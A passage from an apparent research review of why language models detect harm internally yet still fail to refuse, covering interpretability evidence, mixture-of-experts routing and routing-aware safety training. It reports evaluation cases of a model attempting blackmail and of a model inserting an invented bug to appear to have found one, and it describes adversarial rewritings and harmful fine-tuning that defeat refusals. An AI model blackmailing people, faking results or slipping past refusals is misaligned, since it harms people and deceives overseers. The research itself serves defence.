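On the competition account, the harm signal reaches the decision at its usual strength, but another influence is stronger. Weakening that influence should restore refusal without changing the harm signal. More severe harms should also still make refusal more likely, whereas severity would make no difference if the connection between the harm signal and the decision were broken.

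Jaipersaud and Creager's results fit this prediction, since severity still affected their model's choice, but they didn't measure an internal harm signal. The refusal cliff offers internal evidence, because ablating the attention heads that push the model away from refusal reduced harmful answers. Epifantsev and colleagues found evidence, mainly in one model, that a required answer format can also compete with refusal.

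Competition can look like overwriting, since in both cases removing a component may restore the right answer. To distinguish them, researchers could vary the severity of the harm while the component is active. Under competition, the refusal logit should still rise with severity, even if the model answers every time. If the component overwrites the danger signal, the logit should stay about the same as severity increases.

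### Training connects the signal only in some cases

Training may explain why a model can represent a danger without acting on it. A model that learns to predict text has to distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones to predict what people write about them. A chat model learns when to refuse only in later training. If this later training connects the harm signal to refusal only in the cases it covers, the signal should already exist in the base model, the version before instruction training. The signal should then fail to trigger refusal most often in topics, formats and tasks that the later training left out.

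There is good evidence that the representation forms before instruction training. The models Weng and colleagues studied could already distinguish harmful requests before this training. Du and Hu found something similar when they compared six base models with instruction-trained versions. In the base models, the impossibility direction already separated impossible maths questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of about 0.98.

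Instruction training also brought this direction only slightly closer to the safety-refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions rose by 0.037 on average, with changes in individual model pairs ranging from −0.008 to 0.110. The change was almost exactly zero between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which share pretraining. Du and Hu conclude that the misalignment largely predates instruction training.

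The comparison has limits. Five of the six pairs are Qwen models. A refusal direction counted as verified only if it passed a check against the model's behaviour, and the Llama base model refused too few harmful requests for that check. The Qwen base models passed, so they presumably refused some harmful requests already and aren't clean examples of models without refusal training. Du and Hu couldn't make the same comparison with the direction for acknowledging the problem, because base models don't follow instructions reliably enough.

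Other experiments support the idea that training determines the connection between representation and output. Zhao and colleagues weakened it by fine-tuning models on compliance, and Ootani strengthened it in the tiny models by adding a fifth of the missing questions to their training. Most versions then answered 82% to 96% of the remaining questions correctly. The exception received its input in a form that was hard to decode.

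Later training doesn't cause every failure, though. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen's base models already did worse on odd-length lists than on even-length ones, and instruction training widened the gap. A controlled safety test would leave one kind of harm out of the refusal training. If the explanation is right, the model should represent that harm as clearly as the others, but that representation should affect refusal less.

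### Only some representations are widely available

A model may be able to use some information for one narrow task but not for others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea in Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can use. The researchers borrow the functional part of the theory and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

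They looked for representations that a model can readily put into words. At each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activation *h*ℓ would affect the final activation at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ

Combining *J*ℓ with the output vector for a word gives a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to use that word now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

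The J-space is small, but it had a large effect on reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readout although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 90 problems of this kind, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken concept by another method and split it into the part in the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of a new concept produced the new concept's answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

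MLP blocks in the middle layers also amplified these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Certain attention heads copied them from one token to another. Switching off 1% of the heads, selected for this role, reduced the model's success rate from 54% to 9% when it had to report a concept inserted into its activations.

One experiment resembles a representation-action gap. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered as if the passage were French. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often across these tasks, so its presence didn't show that a particular task depended on it. The experiment used only eight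 passages. The model performed every task correctly without the swap, so it must have gotten the language from somewhere other than the J-space for the tasks the swap didn't affect.

A danger signal outside the J-space could in principle influence word choice or tone without affecting the decision to help. This might also explain why some steering experiments failed. A probe can use the whole activation, most of which lies outside the J-space, so steering along the probe's direction might barely change the part that matters for reasoning. Researchers could test this by splitting a harmfulness direction into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, then steering with each at its natural strength. If the model fails to refuse because too little of the danger signal is in the J-space, only steering with the J-space part should restore refusal. The signal's J-space part should also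 be unusually small for harmful requests that the model answers.

Gurnee and colleagues don't report this experiment. Their 14 tests of what a model can do without its J-space don't include refusal, so it is unclear whether refusing a harmful request depends on the J-space. Removing the J-space barely reduced performance on some tasks, such as classifying sentiment.

In their safety examples, assessments already in the J-space had mixed effects on behaviour. In a blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding directions increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so recognising the test had helped to prevent them. In another evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert an invented one. "Fake" appeared in the readout as it did so. If that word reflects an assessment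 that the action was deceptive, making the assessment widely available was not enough to stop the action. But the word may only describe what the model was planning, and this is a single transcript.

The method is limited because it finds directions by their effects on future words, which guarantees some connection with verbal reports. It also covers only single-token concepts, so it may miss more complex judgments about danger.

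### The probe detected something that accompanies danger

Perhaps the model never represented the danger. A probe can succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies danger, such as alarming words, a certain writing style or the source of the examples. If so, the probe should be less accurate when only one of them is present, as in a harmless question about how to kill a computer process. Steering the model along the probe's direction also shouldn't change its judgments about harm.

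This explanation is hard to rule out for the clinical hazards, the repeated words and the beliefs in the grid game. It fits Zhao and colleagues' results poorly, because their harmfulness score usually stayed low for innocent questions that contained alarming words, and steering the model along the harmfulness direction changed its judgments about harm.

Du and Hu also tested whether their impossibility signal only reflected difficulty. Their method separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but hard questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61. It still reached 0.80 on a set of maths questions where length gave no information.

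There may be no sharp boundary between representing danger and representing a combination of things that indicate it. In practice, it matters whether the signal tracks danger across new topics and wordings, and whether it influences the model's explicit judgments about harm. Researchers can test both, and a study that finds neither has not yet shown that the model recognized a danger but failed to act on it.

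### How well the explanations fit the known cases

In the table, "strong" means that intervening on the proposed cause changed the behaviour as predicted and that the main alternative explanations are unlikely. "Moderate" means that interventions or controlled comparisons provide some evidence, but an important alternative explanation remains.

| Explanation | Case | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
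| Different direction | Impossible questions | Weak to moderate | The signal is far from the refusal direction but closer to the one for acknowledging the problem |
| Different direction (entanglement) | Errors on medical exam questions | Weak | Steering didn't help, but the direction may only be a sign of error |
| Weak signal | Impossible questions | Moderate | Strengthening the signal prevents some invented answers |
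| Replaced answer | Repeated words, Llama-3.2-3B | Moderate | Replacing one block's output makes answers follow the count, but the test used few prompts |
| Replaced answer | Repeated words, Llama-3.2-1B | Weak | Removing the block never restores the count |
| Crowding | High counts in two 30-billion-parameter models | Weak to moderate | Crowding accompanies the errors, but late MLP blocks also contribute |
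| Wrong item | Tiny transformers | Strong, for these models only | The answer follows the wrong object when it changes |
| Wrong item | Beliefs in the grid game | Weak | The models may never have worked out the belief |
| Competition | Refusal cliff | Moderate | Removing a few heads reduces harmful answers, but there was no comparable test with random heads |
| Competition | Harmful actions that protect a goal | Moderate | Severity and importance both affect the choice, but nobody measured the internal signal |
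| Competition | Multiple-choice answers | Weak to moderate | Refusal recovers only slightly |
| Training history | Models fine-tuned to comply | Strong | Behaviour changes while the harm signal hardly does |
| Training history | Impossible questions | Weak to moderate | Recognition precedes instruction training, but most of the evidence comes from Qwen |
| Limited availability | No known case involving refusal | Untested | The experiments concern other tasks |
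| Correlate of danger | Clinical hazards in real messages | Moderate | The source of the cases could explain much of the probe's success |
| Undetermined | Clinical hazards written by a physician | None favoured | The interventions lacked adequate controls |
| Undetermined | Help with surveillance and scientific fraud | None favoured | Nobody recorded activations while the models were helping |

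## Is expert selection a further point of failure in mixture-of-experts models?

Some of the models discussed so far, such as Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, run only part of their network on each token, so a component that would turn a harm signal into a refusal might not run. The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the one large MLP block of an ordinary transformer layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them per token, so each token uses about 3.4 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. Mixtral has eight larger experts per layer and runs two per token.

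The router first gives each expert *i* a score. In most models, this is the dot product of the token's activation *x* with a vector *r*ᵢ that the router learned for that expert:

*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · *x*

A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The router then keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, which is known as top-*k* selection. The layer runs them, multiplies each output *E*ᵢ(*x*) by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

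*y* = *g* · *F*(*x*) + Σ *w*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the selected experts

*F* is a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores, and *g* is its weight, often 1. Some models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, have no shared expert. To set *w*ᵢ, some models rescale the selected experts' *p*ᵢ to add up to 1, while others use *p*ᵢ directly, which gives a total below 1. The layer then adds *y* to the residual stream.

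This choice of experts is called expert routing, and most changes to it are harmless. Expert routing causes a routing failure only if the model would have refused with different experts, given the same harm signal.

### A refusal that depends on one expert

Suppose a layer runs two experts per token and rescales their weights to add up to 1. When the harm feature is active, one expert adds 4 times its weight to the refusal logit. Two harmful requests both produce a harm feature of 1, and the router gives this expert a score of 1.3 both times. The requests differ only in the router's score for one of the other two experts.

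| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Score of rival A | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score of the refusal expert | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Score of rival B | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Experts that run | A and the refusal expert | A and B |
| Weight of the refusal expert | 0.45 | 0 |
| Added to the refusal logit | 1.8 | 0 |
| Harm feature, as read by a probe | 1 | 1 |

The weight for the first request is exp(1.3) / (exp(1.3) + exp(1.5)) = 0.45, and 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. For the second request, rival B pushes the refusal expert into third place, so the refusal expert contributes nothing. Skipping an expert removes nothing from the residual stream, so the harm feature remains there and a probe still detects it.

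The sudden drop comes from top-*k* selection. If all three experts ran with their softmax weights, the refusal expert's weight would fall only from 0.32 to 0.30, and its contribution from 1.28 to 1.20. Rival B's score might rise for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the language or format of the request.

Expert selection can also make steering results misleading. Suppose each extra unit of the harm feature raises the refusal expert's score by 0.5 and doesn't affect the other experts' scores. For the second request, adding 0.1 to the feature raises the score to 1.35, which is still too low for the expert to be selected, so the refusal logit doesn't change. Adding 0.3 raises the score to 1.45, so the expert runs with a weight of 0.49 and adds about 2 to the refusal logit. An experimenter who tried only the smaller increase might mistake this for a readout failure.

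In a real model, one missed expert is less likely to determine whether the model refuses. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert selections for every token, and many experts may contribute to a refusal. But if later components amplify an expert's output, its indirect effect could be much larger than its own contribution, as with the gate head that Frank describes.

### Running fewer experts

Some serving software speeds up MoE models by running fewer experts than the models used in training. This roughly tests whether refusal depends on the omitted experts. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) compared models running all their usual experts with the same models running about two thirds of them. The table shows the share of 472 harmful requests that seven models answered when the prompt also told them not to refuse.

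| Model | Rescales the weights | Harmful answers, usual experts | Change with fewer experts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | No | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | Yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

The three increases are statistically significant, but a language model labelled the answers. When people labelled them, the increase was 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. General ability declined little, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU falling by at most 1.8 points. Without the instruction not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE answered no more harmful requests than before.

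All three affected models use the softmax weights without rescaling them, so running fewer experts both removes some experts and lowers the total expert weight, which reduces the group's contribution to the residual stream. Reducing the total weight alone increased harmful answers in all three models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased them only in Qwen1.5-MoE, so it is the only one of the three with evidence that the missing experts themselves mattered.

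Most of the change arose while the models processed the prompt and produced the first token of the reply. In Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE, running fewer experts shifted the activation at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards the harmless side. Undoing this shift removed 97% and 71%, respectively, of the increase that began at the first token. But that direction may partly reflect recognition of harm, so the models may have represented the requests as less harmful when they ran fewer experts, in which case there would be no gap between representation and action.

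### Harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Eighteen of its 19 layers have 128 experts each, six of which run on each token. The model also has shared experts. It refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages than in English. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan traced this difference through the network using 100 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

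The middle layers largely discard the language of the request. A probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at the last layer. Guessing would give 17%. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for different languages were also very similar, with an average cosine of 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model's uneven refusals are not a failure to detect harm. This needs qualifying, because a cosine does not measure the strength of the signals. The distance between harmful and harmless requests was 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so the signal was weaker there by a third or more. Probes for harm were also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

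A difference of this size could matter, because in the simple refusal score used earlier, weakening the harm signal from 10 to 6.5 would turn the refusal into an answer. Strengthening the signal in the Indian languages to its English level would show how much of the difference in refusals the weaker signal explains, but the paper doesn't report this test.

### One push and many pushes

Refusal seems to form late. Kompella and Mahajan averaged the model's activations at the verdict separately for cases where it refused and cases where it complied. The distance between the two averages grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer, and the difference was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction throughout, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Neither result is strong evidence. Activations often grow longer in later layers, which would increase the distance anyway, and the low cosine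 may reflect that they measured harmfulness at the request but refusal at the verdict.

In the steering experiments, the logit lens showed that adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, immediately raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.70. The increase had shrunk to 0.62 by layer 14, and at the last layer the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without steering. But when the researchers added the direction at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

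Later components can therefore respond to the harm signal in the Indian languages, which argues against a readout failure. It is less clear that the signal has to be renewed at every token. Adding the direction once was judged by the probability of refusal words at one position, while adding it repeatedly was judged by what the model wrote. At that one position, the last layer gave refusal words a probability of around 10⁻¹⁷ whether or not the direction was added. A reasoning model normally starts with its chain of thought, so a refusal word would be unlikely there even if the eventual answer had changed. A fairer comparison would add the direction once and then let the model finish its answer.

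In a separate comparison, the effect of repeated pushes also depended on the layer. They restored refusal in 80% to 93% of cases at layers 5 to 10, but in 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. This suggests that the harm signal has most of its influence before or around the middle of the network.

### The writer, the opposer and the cost of each repair

To find the components behind the late change, Kompella and Mahajan multiplied each block's output by the gradient of the refusal logit. This estimates the block's contribution to that logit, including its effects through later blocks. Two blocks in the last layer stood out. The MoE block, which the paper calls the writer, contributed 9.5 towards refusal, and the attention block, which it calls the opposer, contributed 8.9 against it.

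The researchers then tried to increase refusal by changing these components, and measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text to see how much the changes worsened its predictions. Higher perplexity means worse predictions, and a ratio of 2 means that perplexity doubled.

| Change in the last layer | Previously answered harmful requests now refused | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
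| Attention block at half strength | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention block at quarter strength | 37% | 1.92 |
| MoE block at double strength | 50% (only six cases, with degraded text) | 2.16 |
| Shared expert at triple strength | 0% | 23.7 |
| Editing eight selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Switching off four selected attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention block's output was clearly the best of these repairs, and with it the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Strengthening the writer quickly damaged the text. The edits to individual heads are less conclusive than they look, because most of those answers ended before the model had refused or complied. The repeated push at layer 10 restored more refusals than any repair in the table, but the researchers didn't measure its effect on perplexity. The success rates also come from different sets of requests, so small differences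 between them mean little.

These results favour competition as an explanation, as did the findings on the attention heads behind the refusal cliff. Expert selection plays little part in either case. In Sarvam-30B, the last layer's shared expert, which the router can't leave out, is also one of the main contributors to refusal.

### Different experts for different languages

Kompella and Mahajan used a separate measurement to argue that expert selection is a further point of failure. For each language and layer, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. They then compared each Indian language's list with the English one by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list. This overlap was 0.43 at layer 11, in the middle of the network, and 0.03 at the last layer. About six of the ten experts therefore matched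 at layer 11, and on average fewer than one matched at the last layer.

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that refusals may be uneven across languages because the model routes a shared harm signal to different late experts for each language, and some of those experts are worse at turning it into a refusal. They didn't test this by running the English experts on a request in another language.

The low overlap could also be noise. Two random lists of ten from 128 experts would have an overlap of about 0.04, so the last layer is at chance. This would happen if each language relied on different experts, but also if the use of late experts barely depended on harm in any language, since the top ten would then be mostly accidental. Comparing two lists from separate halves of the English requests would help distinguish these possibilities. If those lists didn't match either, the low overlap between languages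 would not be evidence that they rely on different experts.

The experts that distinguish between categories of harm overlapped somewhat more at the last layer, at 0.12, so some agreement remains there. Also, 90% to 95% of the model's reasoning about Indian-language requests is in English script. If the refusal forms during this reasoning, the experts that process the original request in the last layer may not matter much.

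### A partial replication

Some of these findings recur in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The gradient method again found a late MoE block that contributed to refusal and an attention block that opposed refusal equally strongly. Output attribution had shown almost no contribution from attention, which again suggests that output attribution can miss important components. The overlap between harm-related experts also peaked in the middle of the network and fell to chance at the end.

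The repairs did not transfer as well. Weakening the opposing attention block left perplexity unchanged, but Kompella and Mahajan do not report how often this restored refusals. Strengthening the MoE blocks raised the refusal rate by at most 24 points, to 59%, and larger changes made the text incoherent. They suggest that Sarvam-30B is easier to adjust because it has a shared expert, although strengthening that expert threefold did more damage than any other repair. The Qwen model doesn't write a chain of thought, so they can't use it to confirm that refusal develops during generation.

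### Do models have safety experts?

If a few experts were responsible for refusal, the router could easily cause a failure to refuse by not selecting them. Several studies report such "safety experts" after finding that harmful prompts activate some experts more often than harmless prompts do. Researchers disagree mainly about what this difference shows.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) recorded which expert received the highest score in each layer at the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In gpt-oss-20b, a few experts scored highest much more often for one group of prompts than for the other, while most showed no difference. But this model runs four experts per token, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting only the first ignores most of the computation.

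When the researchers counted all four, the entropy of the differences, which measures how widely they spread over experts, rose by 38%. They conclude that the apparent concentration largely disappears. That wording is somewhat strong, because some concentration seems to remain in gpt-oss. Its entropy was still only about 2.0, compared with 3.2 in Mixtral, where no small group of experts stood out.

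Marbut and colleagues also tested whether the experts selected more often for harmful prompts carry the refusal signal. They computed a separate refusal direction from each expert's output and measured how strongly it affected refusal. Across three models and three system prompts, the rank correlation between this effect and the difference in routing frequency ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. In gpt-oss, directions from experts chosen for their routing frequency affected refusal more than those from random experts, but this was not the case in Mixtral or OLMoE. The gpt-oss result comes from a version that had to answer without its usual chain of thought.

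Routing frequency was still somewhat informative. For each of the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the researchers found the expert whose direction most resembled the refusal direction of its whole layer, then checked its rank among all the model's experts by routing difference. It ranked between 1st and 155th of 256 in Mixtral, 56th and 288th of 768 in gpt-oss, and 134th and 269th of 1,024 in OLMoE. On average it was about a fifth of the way down the list, whereas a random expert would be halfway down. Part of this advantage could come from the layer, if routing differences are generally larger in the layers that matter most for refusal.

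An expert that activates more often on harmful prompts may help recognise harm without contributing to refusal. Marbut and colleagues raise this possibility and cite Lai and colleagues, who distinguish experts that detect harm from experts that control the response. Zhao and colleagues found the same distinction between harmfulness and refusal directions. A list of experts that respond to harmful prompts could therefore miss the experts needed for refusal.

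Harmful prompts also share many of their most active experts with harmless ones. Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, compared 500 prompts of each kind in five models. Harmful prompts used a slightly narrower range of experts, but four to seven of the ten most active experts were the same for both groups. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from another dataset. AdvBench prompts often resemble one another, which alone could explain the narrower range. The researchers also warn that frequent use of an expert doesn't show that it has much influence.

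### What experts specialise in

Experts rarely have a single purpose, although the label "safety expert" suggests one. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used sparse autoencoders to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then grouped the features by meaning. If an expert specialised in a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. On average they fell into about 11 groups in both gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, compared with about 17 expected for random features.

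Lasy and colleagues suggest that it is efficient for one expert to handle several unrelated subjects, because these seldom occur in the same passage and so interfere little with each other. Training also rewards the router for using all its experts about equally, which makes it less likely to send, for example, every token of a medical text to a single medical expert. An expert that often runs on harmful prompts may therefore have several other functions, and the router may be selecting it for any of them.

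Other studies question whether experts specialise neatly. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that experts specialise according to the geometry of the activations, which need not match human categories. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that a small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing weight in every subject they tested. If these experts were mainly responsible for refusals, the router would seldom leave them out, but the study didn't examine refusal. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) examined safety in two models that process images and text, and found signals associated with refusal across many layers and experts.

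### Topic, harm and refusal

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic, so a difference in routing may have nothing to do with safety. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated topic from safety with three comparisons. In the first, they gave a model the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and recorded the eight experts with the most weight in each layer. The table shows how many of the eight experts the two cases shared on average, with refusals of two different requests as a control.

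| Model | Refusal and compliance, same request | Refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

In gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V2, the router selected almost the same experts whether the model refused or complied, and changing the request affected the selection much more. In Qwen3, the difference between these two effects was small when measured by the experts selected, but large when measured by all the router's weights.

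In the second comparison, the researchers added a prefix that told the model to refuse ordinary coding and translation requests. At least seven of the eight experts stayed the same within each task, but only 2.93 were the same between refusals of coding requests and refusals of translation requests. *RARE* (2026) reports the same pattern from very similar tests.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router mainly follows the topic, and that safety behaviour may be inside the experts chosen for that topic. If so, the router is less likely to be sending harmful requests to a special group of refusal experts. The experts for some topics might then have learned to refuse better than others, which could help explain why refusal varies so much between subjects, as in Bugaud's study, but nobody has tested that connection.

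The third comparison supports the conclusion less well. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, such as destroying and creating a family's happiness. Routing differed by 0.10 within these pairs, compared with about 0.23 between two random requests. The difference within pairs was therefore more than 40% as large, which is not obviously small. The paper lists only seven pairs, and changing the intent also changed some of the words.

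The first comparison pooled the router's weights over the whole continuation, so a brief difference at the start would hardly affect the result. But the choice to refuse often becomes visible at the start. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer experts, 92 of the 101 responses that became harmful already differed from the original at the first token. In the first comparison, the researchers also supplied the refusal or answer, so the model did not choose between them. The results are evidence against a separate set of experts for writing refusals, but an expert selected at one critical token could still determine whether the model refuses.

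### Editing the router's scores

Changing the router's choices directly gives stronger evidence of what those choices do. In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in gpt-oss-20b while it solved competition maths problems. They summarised the model's internal state with 64 readings based on the Jacobian lens, the method Gurnee and colleagues used to find representations a model can put into words.

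The selected experts and their weights were enough to reconstruct many of these readings, with a median correlation of 0.69 to 0.86 depending on the model and setting. The relationship became much weaker when the researchers swapped the routing records of different attempts at the same problem, so expert selection can vary with what the model is doing even within one topic.

The first experiment raised the router scores of experts that pushed the model towards splitting a problem into cases. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to zero, and 98% of the attempts reached the length limit. A sham edit of the same strength, aimed at unrelated experts, damaged accuracy just as badly. But the intended edit also produced very long lists of cases, with up to 100 numbered headings in one attempt, while none of the 160 attempts with the sham edit did. The choice of experts therefore affected how the model failed,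 but almost any edit of that size could have caused the loss of accuracy.

The second experiment tested whether lowering the scores of five experts that were more active in unsuccessful attempts would improve the model's reasoning. Answers became 46 tokens shorter on average, whereas a sham edit made them 48 tokens longer. On one geometry problem, the model stopped guessing from decimal values and derived the exact answer. It also solved that problem in two of 16 attempts with the sham edit, so the example is only suggestive. The effect on accuracy over 12 problems was small, with 40.6% correct with the edit, 38.0% without it and 35.9% with the sham edit.

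These edits show that expert selection can change the course of a model's reasoning, but neither experiment involved a danger that the model recognised and ignored. Chen and colleagues' sham edits would also work well in tests of refusal. Researchers could take pairs of requests with equally strong harm signals, one refused and one answered, and run the answered request with the experts selected for the refused one. If the model then refused, and an equally large but unrelated change of experts didn't make it refuse, expert selection would have caused the failure.

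## How should models with conditional computation be designed and tested in view of this?

Safety training can make a mixture-of-experts model refuse harmful requests by changing what the experts compute or by training the router to send those requests to other experts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that improvements from rerouting are fragile, because the experts behind the harmful answers remain in the model and a new prompt may reach them.

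### Training selected experts

Their method, RASA, uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim. The model refuses the plain version but answers an adversarial rewriting. For each expert, the researchers compute

Δ = P(expert runs | adversarial prompt) − P(expert runs | refused prompt)

They treat the experts with the largest Δ, about 10% to 15% of the total, as safety-critical. With the router frozen, they train only these experts to refuse the adversarial prompts. Then they freeze the experts and train the router with this loss, averaged over layers:

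loss = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the router's average probability for expert *i* on the refused prompts and *q*ᵢ is its average probability on the adversarial ones. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The table shows results after training on three types of adversarial prompt.

| Model | Safe responses to the three types | Harmless requests refused |
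|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47%, 10%, 24% | 17% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100%, 100%, 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4%, 4%, 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 100%, 100%, 100% | 24% |

General ability did not decline noticeably. The main drawback is the rise in unnecessary refusals, especially in Qwen3. The method needs little compute: for Qwen3, selecting the experts took about 1.5 hours on one GPU, and each of three training rounds took 9 minutes on four GPUs. But the protection depends on which attacks the training covers. When the researchers trained Qwen3 on only one type of attack, it responded safely to between 0% and 50% of the prompts from each of the other types.

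To test whether the improvement depended on routing, the researchers recorded which experts the original OLMoE chose on adversarial prompts, then forced the trained models to use the same experts while processing the prompt. Safe responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61% in the models trained by ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, but only to 94–96% in those trained with RASA.

This supports the claim that ordinary fine-tuning relies partly on rerouting. The test is easier for RASA, though, because RASA changed the routing much less than full fine-tuning did (a KL divergence of about 0.005, compared with 0.02 to 0.05). Forcing the old routing on the fully fine-tuned model therefore disturbs it more, and an unrelated change of the same size might also have weakened its refusals.

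It is also doubtful that RASA repairs a small set of special experts. RASA selected different experts from batch to batch, and in OLMoE it eventually selected 234 to 265 of them, depending on the attack. Between 86% and 96% of these were in the first four layers, which have 256 experts in total, so RASA trained at least three quarters of the experts in those layers. Early layers respond strongly to wording, which adversarial rewriting changes, so the method may mainly help the model recognise disguised requests. The researchers did not measure the harm signal before and after training, which would have tested this.

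Liang and colleagues also restored the selected experts to their original weights, and safe responses fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts left safe responses at 92%, but RASA had never changed most of those experts, so training random experts is a better comparison. Training random experts also stopped the attack used in training, but it raised unnecessary refusals by another 22 to 72 percentage points. Choosing which experts to train therefore seems to matter more for avoiding unnecessary refusals than for stopping the attack.

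### Keeping routing stable during fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a model can weaken its refusals, even unintentionally. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that the router's probabilities on harmful requests also drift during fine-tuning. Their method, SafeMoE, periodically penalises the KL divergence between the fine-tuned router's probabilities and the original router's on 100 harmful requests.

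In one test, OLMoE answered none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples, it answered 62% of them, compared with 5% when the penalty was used. The penalty left its summarisation score almost unchanged and made training about 2% longer. In gpt-oss-20b, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 84% to 7%.

SafeMoE clearly preserves refusals, but routing may not be the reason. Routing drift and harmful answers rose together during training, but two effects of fine-tuning could do that without one causing the other. The penalty also changes the weights that produce the router's input, so it may work by keeping the model's activations on harmful requests close to their original values. Applying the same penalty to random directions in the activations would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues found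 that refusals and answers to the same request use nearly the same experts, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting routing.

SafeMoE and RASA solve different problems. SafeMoE preserves the original routing, so it can't be expected to stop attacks that already worked on the original model. When Liang and colleagues tested it against adversarial prompts, it raised OLMoE's rate of safe responses by only 6 to 8 percentage points.

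### Putting safety training in a shared expert

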